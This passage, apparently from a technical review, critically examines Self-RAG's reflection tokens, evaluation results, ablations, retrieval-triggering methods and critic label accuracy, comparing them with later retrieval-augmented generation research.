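Hosseini and Eftekhari combine the released 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model's three token scores for each passage with a relevance score from a separate model that reads the question and the passage together. They replace the weighted sum with nine rules in fuzzy logic, which lets a score count as partly low and partly medium. One rule rates a passage as poor if support is low, and another does the same if the outside relevance score is low. The system tunes the boundaries between low, medium and high on 600 questions with known answers. If the two best candidates have similar scores or disagree in meaning, the generator writes a new answer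 from both passages.

The complete system beat Self-RAG by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points on PubHealth, ARC-Challenge and PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects. These small gains reflect the outside model and the extra writing step as well as the rules. The rules also don't fully remove the problem that motivated them. If a sentence is helpful but contradicted, one rule gives it "poor" for low support, another gives it "good" for high relevance and usefulness, and the final score blends the two.

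*Token-Guard* (2026) combines soft scores and cut-offs without using reflection tokens. It computes a weighted score for each segment from the model's internal states. It keeps segments that score above an upper threshold and rewrites the weakest part of those in a band below it, so a doubtful segment doesn't have to be kept whole or discarded.

### Why a threshold needs better probabilities than a ranking

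When software ranks candidates by a single score, only the order of the scores affects which candidate it chooses, so a generator could overstate every support probability and still put the best-supported sentence first.

A threshold compares a probability with a fixed number, so the probability should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the judgement is correct. Suppose an operator accepts sentences that the generator rates at least 90 percent likely to be fully supported, expecting at most one in ten to fall short. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, three in ten might fall short instead. Training on the critic's labels doesn't guarantee that Self-RAG's probabilities are calibrated, so this has to be measured. Even if the Retrieve probability matched those labels perfectly, it would show how often the critic recommends a search for similar requests, which may differ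 from how often a search improves the answer.

Self-RAG ranks candidates by adding several scores together. This is more demanding than ranking by one score, because the scores need comparable scales for the totals to come out in the right order. Suppose the generator exaggerates support, so that candidate A's support score rises from 0.75 to 0.95 and candidate B's from 0.925 to 0.98. B is still better supported, but its lead has shrunk from 0.175 to 0.03. With the support weight doubled, B won before the exaggeration, but A now wins by 3.125 to 2.885.

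A developer can choose a threshold from data instead of trusting the probabilities. *URAG*, the benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval systems, does this for multiple-choice answers with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Run the system on questions with known answers, and record 1 minus the probability it gives to each correct answer. A high number means that the system rated the correct answer as unlikely.
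2. Choose an acceptable rate of misses, such as 10 percent.
3. Sort the recorded numbers and find the cut-off that matches this rate. With 99 questions and a 10 percent rate, it is the 90th smallest number.
4. On a new question, keep every option whose own number is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.65, for example, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.35. The options kept will include the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time on average, provided that the new questions resemble the old ones. This holds even if the system is badly calibrated, although it may then have to keep many options. The guarantee covers the answer, not whether a passage supports it. Setting a comparable threshold for the support token would require sentences whose support people had already checked.

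### Weighing evidence one token at a time

Self-RAG generates a whole sentence from one passage and then evaluates the result. Two methods from 2026 intervene as the model generates each token, using its ordinary next-token probabilities instead of reflection tokens.

*Grounded Decoding* (2026) runs the same model on two inputs. One contains the question and the retrieved documents, and the other contains only the documents. Both also include the answer so far. The method blends the two sets of next-token probabilities, using an adjustable grounding weight to set how strongly the documents-only version influences the result. This weight has a similar purpose to Self-RAG's support weight, but it can change the wording of a sentence, whereas Self-RAG's weight only affects the choice among finished sentences. The method requires an additional pass through the model for every token.

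*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each document its own stream of next-token predictions. A document-level score, computed once, estimates whether the document contains enough to answer the question. A token-level score, recomputed at every step, measures how clearly the document points to a particular next token. The two scores determine which streams the method favours and which it steers away from, so the preferred document can change mid-sentence.

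The token-level score needs no special training, so there is no critic whose errors the model could learn. But a model can be confident about the next word because the passage contains it, because the grammar leaves little choice, or because it remembers the fact from training, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Self-RAG's support token at least records a judgement about whether the passage supports the finished sentence.

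## Did the method improve answers and citations?

In the 2023 tests, Self-RAG answered questions more accurately than a fine-tuned Llama 2 of the same size on most tasks, and its citations scored far higher. Some of the citation gap is due to the test setup. The experiments also only partly separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the passages.

### The 2023 tests

Asai and colleagues used six tasks:

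| Task | What the system does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Answers 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month | Whether the output contains the correct answer |
| TriviaQA | Answers 11,313 trivia questions | Whether the output contains the correct answer |
| PubHealth | Marks public health claims true or false | Accuracy |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers multiple-choice science questions | Accuracy |
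| Biographies | Writes a short life of a named person | FactScore, the share of individual claims that a reference source supports |
| ASQA | Writes long answers to ambiguous questions | Correctness, fluency and citations |

The tests were zero-shot, so the prompts contained instructions but no worked examples. However, Self-RAG had been trained on some of the same kinds of question. Its training data included ASQA and 2,147 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge.

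The most informative baseline is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Asai and colleagues fine-tuned on the same requests and answers as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens. It received passages only at test time. They also tested ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Alpaca (here, Llama 2 trained to follow instructions), each with and without passages.

| Measure | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with passages | Self-RAG 7B | ChatGPT with passages |
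|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 48.7 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA | 57.3 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth | 64.3 | 72.4 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 65.8 | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| Biographies | 78.2 | 81.2 | Not reported |
| ASQA, exact match | 31.0 | 30.0 | 40.7 |
| ASQA, fluency (MAUVE) | 51.2 | 74.3 | 79.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 | 76.6 |

Self-RAG's 6.2-point lead over the fine-tuned model on PopQA is unlikely to be luck, since the standard error of each score is only about 1.3 points with 1,399 questions. The 1.5-point lead on ARC-Challenge could much more easily be luck.

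The fine-tuned model also shows how much of Self-RAG's lead over other baselines comes from its training answers. On PubHealth, Alpaca 7B with passages scored 40.2, worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning on Self-RAG's requests and answers raised the score to 64.3, closing about three quarters of the gap to Self-RAG's 72.4. On ARC-Challenge, the same step closed more than nine tenths of the gap. For biographies, most of the gain came from the passages. Llama 2 7B rose from 44.5 to 78.0 when it received them, with no further training, and Self-RAG scored only 3.2 points higher.

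Some of the paper's summary claims are too broad. Without passages, ChatGPT beat the larger, 13-billion-parameter Self-RAG on TriviaQA (74.3 to 69.3) and ARC-Challenge (75.3 to 73.1), although Asai and colleagues state that Self-RAG outperforms ChatGPT on open-domain questions, reasoning and fact verification. Adding passages lowered ChatGPT's PubHealth score from 70.1 to 54.7, so Self-RAG's large lead in the table is over a version of ChatGPT that the passages had made worse. Alpaca 13B with passages beat Self-RAG 13B on ASQA exact match, 34.8 to 31.7, even though the paper claims the best results on every task among models without proprietary training data.

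### Why the citation gap is so wide

Besides precision, the ASQA benchmark measures citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that its citations support. A model can score badly on both by writing unsupported text or by failing to cite its sources properly.

Self-RAG and the baselines had different instructions for ASQA. The baselines were told to answer concisely, using only the search results, and to cite them with bracketed numbers. Self-RAG was told to write a long answer that included every correct answer, with no instruction to cite. It didn't need one because it writes each sentence from a single known passage, which can serve as the citation.

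The fine-tuned Llama 2 was trained without passages, so it had little preparation for citing them. Its precision of 5.0 may reflect missing or misplaced citations as much as unsupported sentences. A useful control would have been to automatically cite the passage closest to each finished sentence, but Asai and colleagues report no such control.

ChatGPT had no reflection tokens, but its citation precision was 65.1 and its citation recall was higher than Self-RAG's. So in 2023, at least a more capable model could cite sources well without the tokens. Self-RAG's achievement was to get similar citation scores from a small open model.

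Self-RAG's citations were better on ASQA, but its answers were not more correct. ASQA's exact-match score measures whether a long answer contains the expected short answers, and Asai and colleagues noticed that longer outputs could inflate it. Self-RAG was instructed to include every correct answer, which should have raised its score, but it still scored a point below the fine-tuned model.

### What the ablations separate

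An ablation removes part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Asai and colleagues ran theirs with 50,000 training examples on PopQA, PubHealth and 150 questions from ASQA. These are the ones that bear most directly on where the gains came from:

| Variant | What they changed | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|
| No retriever | Trained on requests and answers only | Training passages and all reflection tokens |
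| No critic | Put the top-ranked passage in every training example, without tokens | Tokens, the critic's choice of training passages, and token scores at run time |
| No retrieval | Switched off the search at run time | All passages at run time |
| Top passage only | Always searched, but used only the first result | The choice among several passages |
| No support score | Left the support score out of the beam search | One of the scores used to choose between drafts |

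On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, switching off retrieval lowered the score by 20.8 percentage points, while training without the critic lowered it by 2.9. Access to passages therefore mattered far more than the critic on these questions. The 2.9-point drop is only about one and a half times its standard error, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Asai and colleagues nevertheless describe the gaps between the full system and both training variants as large across tasks.

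Even that small loss can't be attributed to the tokens alone. The critic also helps choose the passage for each training record, whereas the variant without it always trains on the top-ranked passage. At run time, the variant has no token scores for choosing between drafts.

*On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) suggests that the choice of training passages may matter less than one would expect. It compares several ways of choosing documents for fine-tuning models without reflection tokens. Llama 3 8B had an exact-match score of 34.1 on Natural Questions both when trained on random documents and when trained with RetRobust, a method designed to make models resist unhelpful passages. The scores were also nearly equal on two of the other three datasets, but on WebQuestions RetRobust scored 31.7 and random documents 28.7. If Self-RAG behaves similarly, the critic's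 selection of training passages probably explains little of its advantage.

Self-RAG did much worse on PopQA and ASQA when it was restricted to the top passage. This test used the same trained generator, so the result suggests that choosing by Self-RAG's scoring works better than choosing by the retriever's ranking. But that scoring can include the probability of the sentence as well as the three token scores. Separating their effects would require generating the same drafts and choosing between them by sentence probability alone.

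This choice among drafts also complicates the comparison with the fine-tuned Llama 2. That model read its retrieved passages together in one input and wrote one answer, whereas Self-RAG wrote several drafts. On PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, Self-RAG pools the drafts' scores, which works somewhat like a vote. A model without reflection tokens could also write several drafts and take a vote, but there was no such baseline.

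The ASQA test without the support score is the cleanest test of a single token, though a small one.

More training data of the same kind would probably not have helped the plain fine-tuned Llama 2 much. Asai and colleagues trained versions of Self-RAG on 5,000 to 150,000 examples and found that its scores often rose with the amount of data, especially on PopQA and ASQA. The fine-tuned Llama 2 did not improve as much when its training data increased from 50,000 to 150,000 examples.

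Different training data might have helped more. *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* found that models trained on their own generated answers consistently did better at retrieval-based question answering than models trained on reference answers. Self-RAG and its fine-tuned baseline were both trained on reference answers, so neither shows how well a small model without reflection tokens could do with the best available training.

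### Correct answers that weren't in the passages

Asai and colleagues also searched the retrieved passages for each model's correct answers to TriviaQA and PopQA questions, to check how often those answers came from somewhere else. The answer was missing from the passages for 2 percent of Self-RAG 7B's correct answers, compared with 15 percent for Alpaca and 18 percent for Llama 2 Chat 13B. They also report 20 percent for "Alpaca 30B", a model that isn't in their list for this analysis, so the name may be a mistake.

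The result is good evidence that Self-RAG rarely gets an answer right when the passages don't contain it. This helps anyone who wants to check answers against sources, because a correct answer usually has matching text in the passages.

Few of Self-RAG's correct answers are missing from the passages, but that doesn't show that it reads passages more accurately. Suppose two systems each answer 50 questions correctly, and the passages lack one of the first system's answers and nine of the second's. Their rates of missing answers are 2 and 18 percent, but they are equally accurate, and the second can answer more questions without the passages. A low rate can result from making better use of passages, from losing access to facts learned in training, or from both.

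Finding the answer in a passage also doesn't show that the passage supports it, because the passage can mention the right person or date in connection with something else. The model may also have been able to answer without the passage. The check leaves out wrong answers, including those copied from a misleading passage, such as Sam Harris for *The Lie*.

### Later comparisons

Self-RAG was still a respectable baseline in 2026, but it was no longer the best system of its size. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on relation completion. The system receives a subject and a relation, such as the architect Bruno Zevi and "educated at", and has to supply the missing name. Because Self-RAG was built for questions, they rewrote each item as a question.

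Their own method, RC-RAG, searches for paraphrases of the relation (such as "alma mater"), summarises the passages, and passes the summary to a model that writes the answer. It requires no fine-tuning. These are the results on MALT, a dataset of little-documented facts:

| Method | Model that writes the answer | Passages | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Llama 2 Chat 7B | None | 13.6 |
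| RECOMP, which compresses passages | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 10 | 37.1 |
| Self-RAG | Self-RAG 7B | 10 | 54.2 |
| RC-RAG | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 10 | 58.6 |
| RC-RAG | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 59.3 |
| RC-RAG | Mistral 7B | 10 | 60.6 |

Self-RAG beat RECOMP by 17.1 points, but RC-RAG beat Self-RAG by 4.4 points with a model from the same Llama 2 generation. RC-RAG also used GPT-4o-mini to write its paraphrases and summaries, so its result wasn't due to the small model alone. Questions about obscure subjects had been one of Self-RAG's strengths in 2023, but on the rarest relations in another dataset, WikiData5M, the best version of RC-RAG beat both Self-RAG and RECOMP by at least 13.8 points.

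Replacing Llama 2 with a newer model of similar size improved RC-RAG by only 0.7 to 2.0 points on MALT, so Self-RAG's old base model is probably not the main reason it trailed on this task. Better searching and summarising are more likely explanations. Alam and colleagues didn't include a baseline that simply gives Llama 2 the ten passages, so we can't tell from their results how much Self-RAG's training adds to ordinary RAG here.

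*RAG-Instruct* (2025) compares Self-RAG with models trained on a more varied set of retrieval tasks. It reports that Self-RAG improved substantially on its base model for open-ended questions and tasks with fixed answers, but that models trained on the RAG-Instruct data did better, particularly on specialised subjects and on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The multi-hop result fits Self-RAG's design, which can use only one passage for each sentence.

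Some later results labelled "Self-RAG" don't involve the trained model. For example, *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025) uses the name for a procedure in which GPT-4o grades the retrieved documents and writes an answer. The procedure then checks whether the documents support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. If either check fails, the system rewrites the query and searches again, up to three attempts. This procedure uses no reflection tokens and no further training, so its scores are evidence about prompting a strong model to check its work.

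Comparisons have also shifted towards systems that search repeatedly. *LoongReflect* (2026) compares its search agent with thirteen other methods, none of them Self-RAG. One is ReAct, which prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and searching. With Qwen2.5 7B, a newer open model, ReAct averaged 31.0 across seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 19.8 and 23.6 for two simpler retrieval methods and 23.3 without retrieval. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore depended on how the model searched.

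These results don't show whether reflection tokens would still help a current model. A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same answers and passages, one with the tokens and one without. At run time, both copies would get the same passages and write the same number of drafts. The copy without tokens would choose between its drafts by sentence probability or a vote.

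## Is a learned retrieve token better than always retrieving or measuring uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about whether a system should search before answering "What is the capital of France?" Asai and colleagues labelled it "yes" in the examples they gave GPT-4. *RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024) uses it as an example of a question that most language models can answer without a search.

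Self-RAG's Retrieve token records whether documents would help produce a better response, while Zhang and colleagues' label records whether a model already has the answer. A trigger based on the first should search whenever someone asks for a fact, while one based on the second should search only when the model doesn't know the fact.

### A label that describes the request

The other examples for GPT-4 follow the same logic as the France question. Tips for staying healthy and an explanation of cellular respiration get a yes. A short story, an account of a difficult personal decision, a scrambled sentence to put in order and the area of a circle with a radius of 4 get a no. The explanation for the circle is that a search might find the formula but probably not the exact answer.

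Partway through an answer, a factual sentence still calls for a search if the current passage doesn't confirm it, even when the model could write the sentence correctly from memory. This suits a system that must cite its sources, but it can waste searches when only the answer matters.

None of these labels depends on whether the generator can answer correctly without retrieval. Asai and colleagues trained their 7- and 13-billion-parameter generators on the same annotated answers, although the larger one could presumably answer more questions without retrieval.

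### Triggers based on uncertainty or the question

Most alternatives try to estimate whether the model can answer without retrieval. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 methods, including 27 general measures of uncertainty and eight published retrieval methods.

One common measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

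*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)*

The entropy is about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, and about 0.69 when each has 0.5. A gate (a rule that decides whether to search) can use the average entropy over a draft answer or the entropy at its most uncertain token.

Another approach is to sample several answers and measure how well they agree. If a model names a different architect each time, it probably hasn't learned who designed the building. But if it repeats the same mistake every time, the measured uncertainty will be low.

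These are the main triggers, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the alternatives to Self-RAG:

| Trigger | What it uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve token | The request and any text so far | The generator predicts whether to search before it writes a sentence |
| Entropy | Token probabilities in a draft | The system searches if the draft looks uncertain |
| Agreement | Several sampled answers | The system searches if the answers differ too much |
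| FLARE | Token probabilities during writing | The system searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold, then rewrites the text |
| DRAGIN | Token probabilities, ignoring very common words | The system searches at uncertain words and uses the model's attention weights to write the query |
| SeaKR | The model's internal states | The system searches when they indicate uncertainty, and prefers a passage that reduces it |
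| Adaptive-RAG | The question | A separate classifier chooses no search, one search or several |

DRAGIN uses attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, to find the words that matter for the query. Adaptive-RAG's classifier is the most similar to the Retrieve token in this list, because it decides whether to retrieve based on the question, before the model has written any of the answer.

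### What happens when Self-RAG searches less

When Asai and colleagues raised the threshold for the Retrieve token, the model searched much less often on both PubHealth and PopQA. Accuracy fell only a little on PubHealth but more on PopQA, whose questions cover obscure facts that a small model is unlikely to have learned. They report no gain in accuracy from searching less in this test.

Zhang and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter model more directly. They collected 1,271 questions whose answers a model should need to look up, including questions about recent news, invented personal diaries and obscure facts. To filter out easier questions, they asked GPT-4 to answer without a search and kept only those where its answer shared no words with the correct one. They also collected 1,514 questions that GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, could answer from memory.

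These labels suit Self-RAG well. Without passages, it answered 6 percent of the first group correctly and 88 percent of the second. A good gate should therefore search far more often on the first group. Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary models by asking them whether they needed to search:

| System | Search rate when a search is needed | Search rate when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B, threshold 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
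| Self-RAG 7B, threshold 0.5 | 23% | 21% |
| Self-RAG 7B, threshold 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked directly | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 68% | 16% |

The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy of each system's search decisions. GPT-4's figures come from a smaller sample and may overstate its performance, because the questions that need a search were defined partly by its own failures.

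Zhang and colleagues conclude that Self-RAG depends heavily on its threshold. The table also suggests that changing the threshold may not improve the decisions. At 0.5, the only setting where Self-RAG searched on some questions and not others, it searched almost as often when a search wasn't needed as when it was, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

That is roughly what one would expect from the training labels. Nearly all the questions in both groups are factual, and Asai and colleagues' instructions favour searching for facts whether or not the model knows them. But the labels don't explain why Self-RAG searched so rarely. When Zhang and colleagues removed the threshold and let the model decide by writing the retrieve token, it searched on only 0.4 percent of the questions that needed it.

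Self-RAG searched on every question at a threshold of 0.25, so it would also have done so at Asai and colleagues' usual, lower threshold of 0.2. Three quarters of the questions in the first group come from PopQA and TriviaQA, which Asai and colleagues used in their tests. On questions like these, Self-RAG at its usual setting in effect always retrieves, so its accuracy is little evidence that the Retrieve token is a good way to decide when to retrieve.

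Even perfect decisions about when to search would not have raised accuracy on the whole collection. Self-RAG answered 64.3 percent of the questions correctly when it had passages for every question. Searching only for the first group would have avoided 54 percent of the searches but lowered accuracy to about 62.5 percent, because passages also helped with some questions that supposedly didn't need them.

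GPT-3.5 got better at deciding when to search after Zhang and colleagues added the current date and four examples to its prompt, two that needed a search and two that didn't. It then searched on 86 percent of the questions that needed it, up from 49 percent. Its search rate on questions that didn't need it also rose, from about 29 to 49 percent, but the gap between the two rates widened.

### The comparison of 35 methods

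Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods but not Self-RAG, so their results are only indirect evidence about its Retrieve token. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The scores below are the percentage of outputs that contain the correct answer, and the figures in brackets are average searches per question.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search once | Best uncertainty method | DRAGIN |
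|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 (0.81) | 48.0 (2.24) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 (0.96) | 29.8 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 (0.28) | 66.6 (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 (0.98) | 45.6 (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 (0.99) | 43.0 (2.56) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 (0.99) | 13.4 (3.15) |

On Natural Questions, the best uncertainty method beats always searching by only eight questions out of 500. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also picked the best of the 27 methods separately for each dataset, which gives that column an advantage, so some of the small gains are probably luck.

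The TriviaQA result is more convincing. Searching for every question made the model less accurate than never searching, while the best uncertainty method beat both and searched on only 28 percent of questions. On SQuAD and the last three datasets, the best uncertainty method searched on at least 96 percent of questions, so it was almost the same as always searching.

DRAGIN's 7.2-point lead over the best uncertainty method on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably comes from repeated searching. Its questions often require finding one fact before looking up another, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. A single search based on the original question may not find the second fact.

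The evidence doesn't suggest that DRAGIN is better at recognising what the model knows. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher uncertainty score to a question the model gets wrong than to one it gets right. Guessing gives 0.5. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN scored 0.46 and average entropy scored 0.68. IRCoT doesn't measure uncertainty and keeps searching until the model's reasoning reaches an answer. It got 45.4 percent of the questions right, nearly matching DRAGIN, but took 4.38 searches per question.

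Internal states also work better on some questions than others. SeaKR had an AUC of 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is worse than chance. Adaptive-RAG's question classifier did best on 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 0.71.

### How much a perfect decision would help

Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used the same model, retriever and datasets, and included an ideal gate. Its search rates match the share of questions that the model gets wrong unaided, so it evidently searches in exactly those cases. Its scores make it possible to work out how many answers a search corrects and how many it spoils:

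| Dataset, 500 questions each | Right without a search | Wrong answers a search corrects | Right answers a search spoils | Right with the ideal gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 223 | 81 | 56 | 304 |
| SQuAD | 88 | 92 | 24 | 180 |
| TriviaQA | 318 | 50 | 63 | 368 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 159 | 91 | 63 | 250 |
| HotpotQA | 143 | 87 | 25 | 230 |
| MuSiQue | 53 | 29 | 32 | 82 |

On TriviaQA, always searching corrects 50 answers but makes 63 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 13. The model already answers many of these questions correctly without searching, so misleading passages can do more harm. On SQuAD, it answers few questions correctly on its own, and the passages usually help.

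A gate can be more accurate than always searching only by skipping searches that would turn a right answer wrong. On Natural Questions, there are 56 such searches. The best uncertainty method got 256 questions right, compared with 248 for always searching and 304 for the ideal gate, so it achieved only a seventh of the possible gain. A better retriever, or a generator that ignores bad passages more reliably, would reduce the accuracy a gate could add, though the gate could still save searches.

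Marina and colleagues also tried to predict whether a question needs a search without asking the model to draft an answer. They trained classifiers on features of the question, such as its type, the number of reasoning steps it seems to need, and how many people view the Wikipedia pages about the people or things it mentions.

The popularity classifier scored 49.8 percent on Natural Questions, searching on 92 percent of questions. The question-type classifier scored 64.0 percent on TriviaQA, searching on 29 percent. These scores nearly match those from always searching on Natural Questions and never searching on TriviaQA. The classifiers may have learned which policy suits each dataset more than which questions within it need a search. That could still help an operator who knows what kinds of question to expect, and it avoids having to generate a draft.

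### What the decision itself costs

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' figures don't support their broad conclusion that uncertainty methods consistently beat always searching on both efficiency and accuracy. Always searching requires only one call to the model. An uncertainty method needs a draft first, and the model has to write the answer again if the method triggers a search.

For every 100 Natural Questions items, the best uncertainty method saved 19 searches but added about 80 model calls. On TriviaQA, it saved 72 searches and added about 30 calls. The TriviaQA trade is much better, but whether either saves money depends on how much a search costs relative to generating text. The count also seems to treat several sampled answers as one call, so the true cost of methods based on agreement is probably higher.

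The generator predicts a Retrieve token directly from the request, without writing a draft, so deciding whether to search takes almost no extra compute. This advantage over uncertainty measures disappears if the operator has to set the threshold so low that the system searches every time. Self-RAG uses more compute after a search, when it writes multiple drafts.

*L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) tries to make uncertainty gates more efficient. It gives the model a short summary of the relevant document, then searches for details only if the average entropy of the first part of the answer exceeds a threshold. On 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0 with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, this reduced searches by 8 percent with almost no change in accuracy (78.2 percent, compared with 77.8 for always searching). A higher threshold reduced searches by 26 percent but lowered accuracy to 76.0 percent. Voloshyn estimates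 that the method saves 80 to 210 milliseconds per question when a search takes more than half a second. With a faster search, the time spent generating extra text could cancel out the benefit.

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, shorten the draft to 20 tokens. Their preferred measure uses the margin, g, which is the gap between the raw scores of the model's top two choices for each token:

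*uncertainty = the average of exp(−g / 3)*

A gap of 6 contributes about 0.14 to the average, and a gap of 0.6 contributes about 0.82. The exponential makes one very uncertain token count heavily. A draft with gaps of 0 and 12 gets about 0.51, while one with two gaps of 5 gets about 0.19, even though the second draft's average gap is smaller. Ranking by this measure can therefore differ from ranking by the average gap, although Wang and colleagues claim the two are equivalent.

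Their accuracy results also call for caution. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the margin gate scored 57.6 percent, compared with 53.8 for never searching. But it searched on only 0.8 percent of questions, so those searches can't have raised the score by more than 0.8 percentage points. Most of the 3.8-point gain must have another cause, such as a difference in how the system generated its answers.

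In Wang and colleagues' main tests, always searching was worse than never searching on all three datasets, including PopQA, where it lowered Llama 3.1's score from 35.2 to 24.8. In Asai and colleagues' tests, passages raised plain Llama 2 7B's PopQA score from 14.7 to 38.2. The models and retrieval setups differ, but Wang and colleagues' passages were evidently much less helpful to their models, which would make a gate that rarely searches look good.

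Wang and colleagues include a method called "Self-RAG-lite". They excluded methods that require fine-tuning, so it appears to be an ordinary model following a simplified version of the Self-RAG procedure. It therefore isn't a direct test of the learned Retrieve token.

Their results show that uncertainty thresholds need tuning too. At the same entropy threshold of 0.80, Qwen2.5 7B searched on 2.8 percent of TriviaQA questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 52.4 percent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that gates trained on one dataset tended to search more often on another, although accuracy usually fell by less than 4 percent. Operators should therefore recheck the threshold, whether for entropy or a Retrieve token, when they replace the model or receive new kinds of question.

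### Choosing a trigger

The case for using Self-RAG's Retrieve token to improve factual answers is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the token barely distinguished questions that needed a search from those that didn't, and Self-RAG worked best when it searched every time. No comparison described here tests the trained model against an uncertainty gate under the same conditions, so their exact ranking is unknown.

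Always searching is a sensible default when the model knows little about the subject, or when users need sources even for facts it knows. An uncertainty gate skips the search when the model is confident, which would leave those users without sources. Such a gate makes more sense for short questions that the model can often answer alone, especially if searches are slow or the passages are often misleading. For questions that combine several facts, being able to search again seems more important than deciding whether to search the first time.

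The Retrieve token would be most useful where requests for facts are mixed with requests for stories, personal writing or simple editing. Its labels separate these kinds of request, and making the decision takes almost no computation. But Asai and colleagues' six test tasks were all factual, so they don't show how well the trained token tells these requests apart. A developer who mainly wants to avoid unnecessary searches on factual questions would need different labels, perhaps based on which questions the generator can answer without retrieval.

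## What happens to the critic's errors when the generator learns from them?

Self-RAG's training labels can be wrong because GPT-4 mislabelled a case or because the critic failed to predict the label GPT-4 would have given. Asai and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people and how often the critic agreed with GPT-4, but not how often the generator repeats the critic's mistakes. Experiments on other models suggest that the generator will mostly average out random mistakes but learn consistent ones. Self-RAG's rule for choosing training passages probably adds to the problem, because it favours passages that the critic wrongly marked as supporting a sentence.

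### How often the judges agree

Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by judging 20 random cases of each kind themselves. They tested the critic on GPT-4 labels kept out of its training.

| Judgement | GPT-4 agrees with the authors | 95% interval for that rate | Critic agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75 to 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Relevance | 19 of 20 (95%) | 75 to 99.9% | 80.2% |
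| Support | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 to 99% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 to 94% | 73.5% |

The intervals, calculated from the counts, are wide because the samples are small. Even if GPT-4's true rate of agreement with people on support were only 70 percent, about one in every 28 samples of 20 cases would show 18 or more agreements.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. The judges were the paper's authors, and they worked from the same instructions and examples as GPT-4. Their agreement suggests that GPT-4 applied the instructions as intended, but it can't reveal a fault in the instructions, such as the leniently rated sentence about word embeddings.

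A more recent paper, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), reports a lower figure for a similar task. A leading commercial model judged whether answers were consistent with the text supplied to the model that wrote them. It was correct 74.9 percent of the time on TRIVIA+, a benchmark for retrieval systems. This result falls inside the interval, but it doesn't contradict the 90 percent because the instructions and data differ from Self-RAG's.

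The critic agrees with GPT-4 more than 90 percent of the time on two of the four kinds of token, Retrieve and support, although Asai and colleagues state that it does so on most kinds.

The low figure for relevance is surprising because relevance has only two possible values and the most training labels, yet the critic did much better on support, which has three. Asai and colleagues also tried a smaller critic, the 3-billion-parameter FLAN, which did far worse on support (73.1 percent) but slightly better on relevance (82.0 percent). Since two different models reached about the same level on relevance, the labels may be limiting both. GPT-4's random sampling is one possible cause. If GPT-4 marks borderline passages "relevant" on 70 percent of runs, even a critic that has learned this tendency perfectly can agree with it only 70 percent of the time on such passages.

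Errors in the usefulness rating are the most common, but many of them do little harm. When Asai and colleagues disagreed with GPT-4, it was mostly over neighbouring ratings, such as 4 and 5, and the critic often confused those two as well. Under the default weights, moving all the probability from 4 to 5 raises a candidate's total score by 0.25, while moving it from "no support" to "fully supported" raises the total by 1.

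An agreement rate also doesn't show whether the critic is too lenient or too strict. If 900 of 1,000 sentences were fully supported, a judge that approved every sentence would be right 90 percent of the time but wrong about the other 100. Asai and colleagues report neither the mix of labels nor a breakdown of the errors, so we can't tell from their 93.5 percent how often the critic approves an unsupported sentence, which is the error that matters most to someone relying on the citations.

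### How far the critic could be from people

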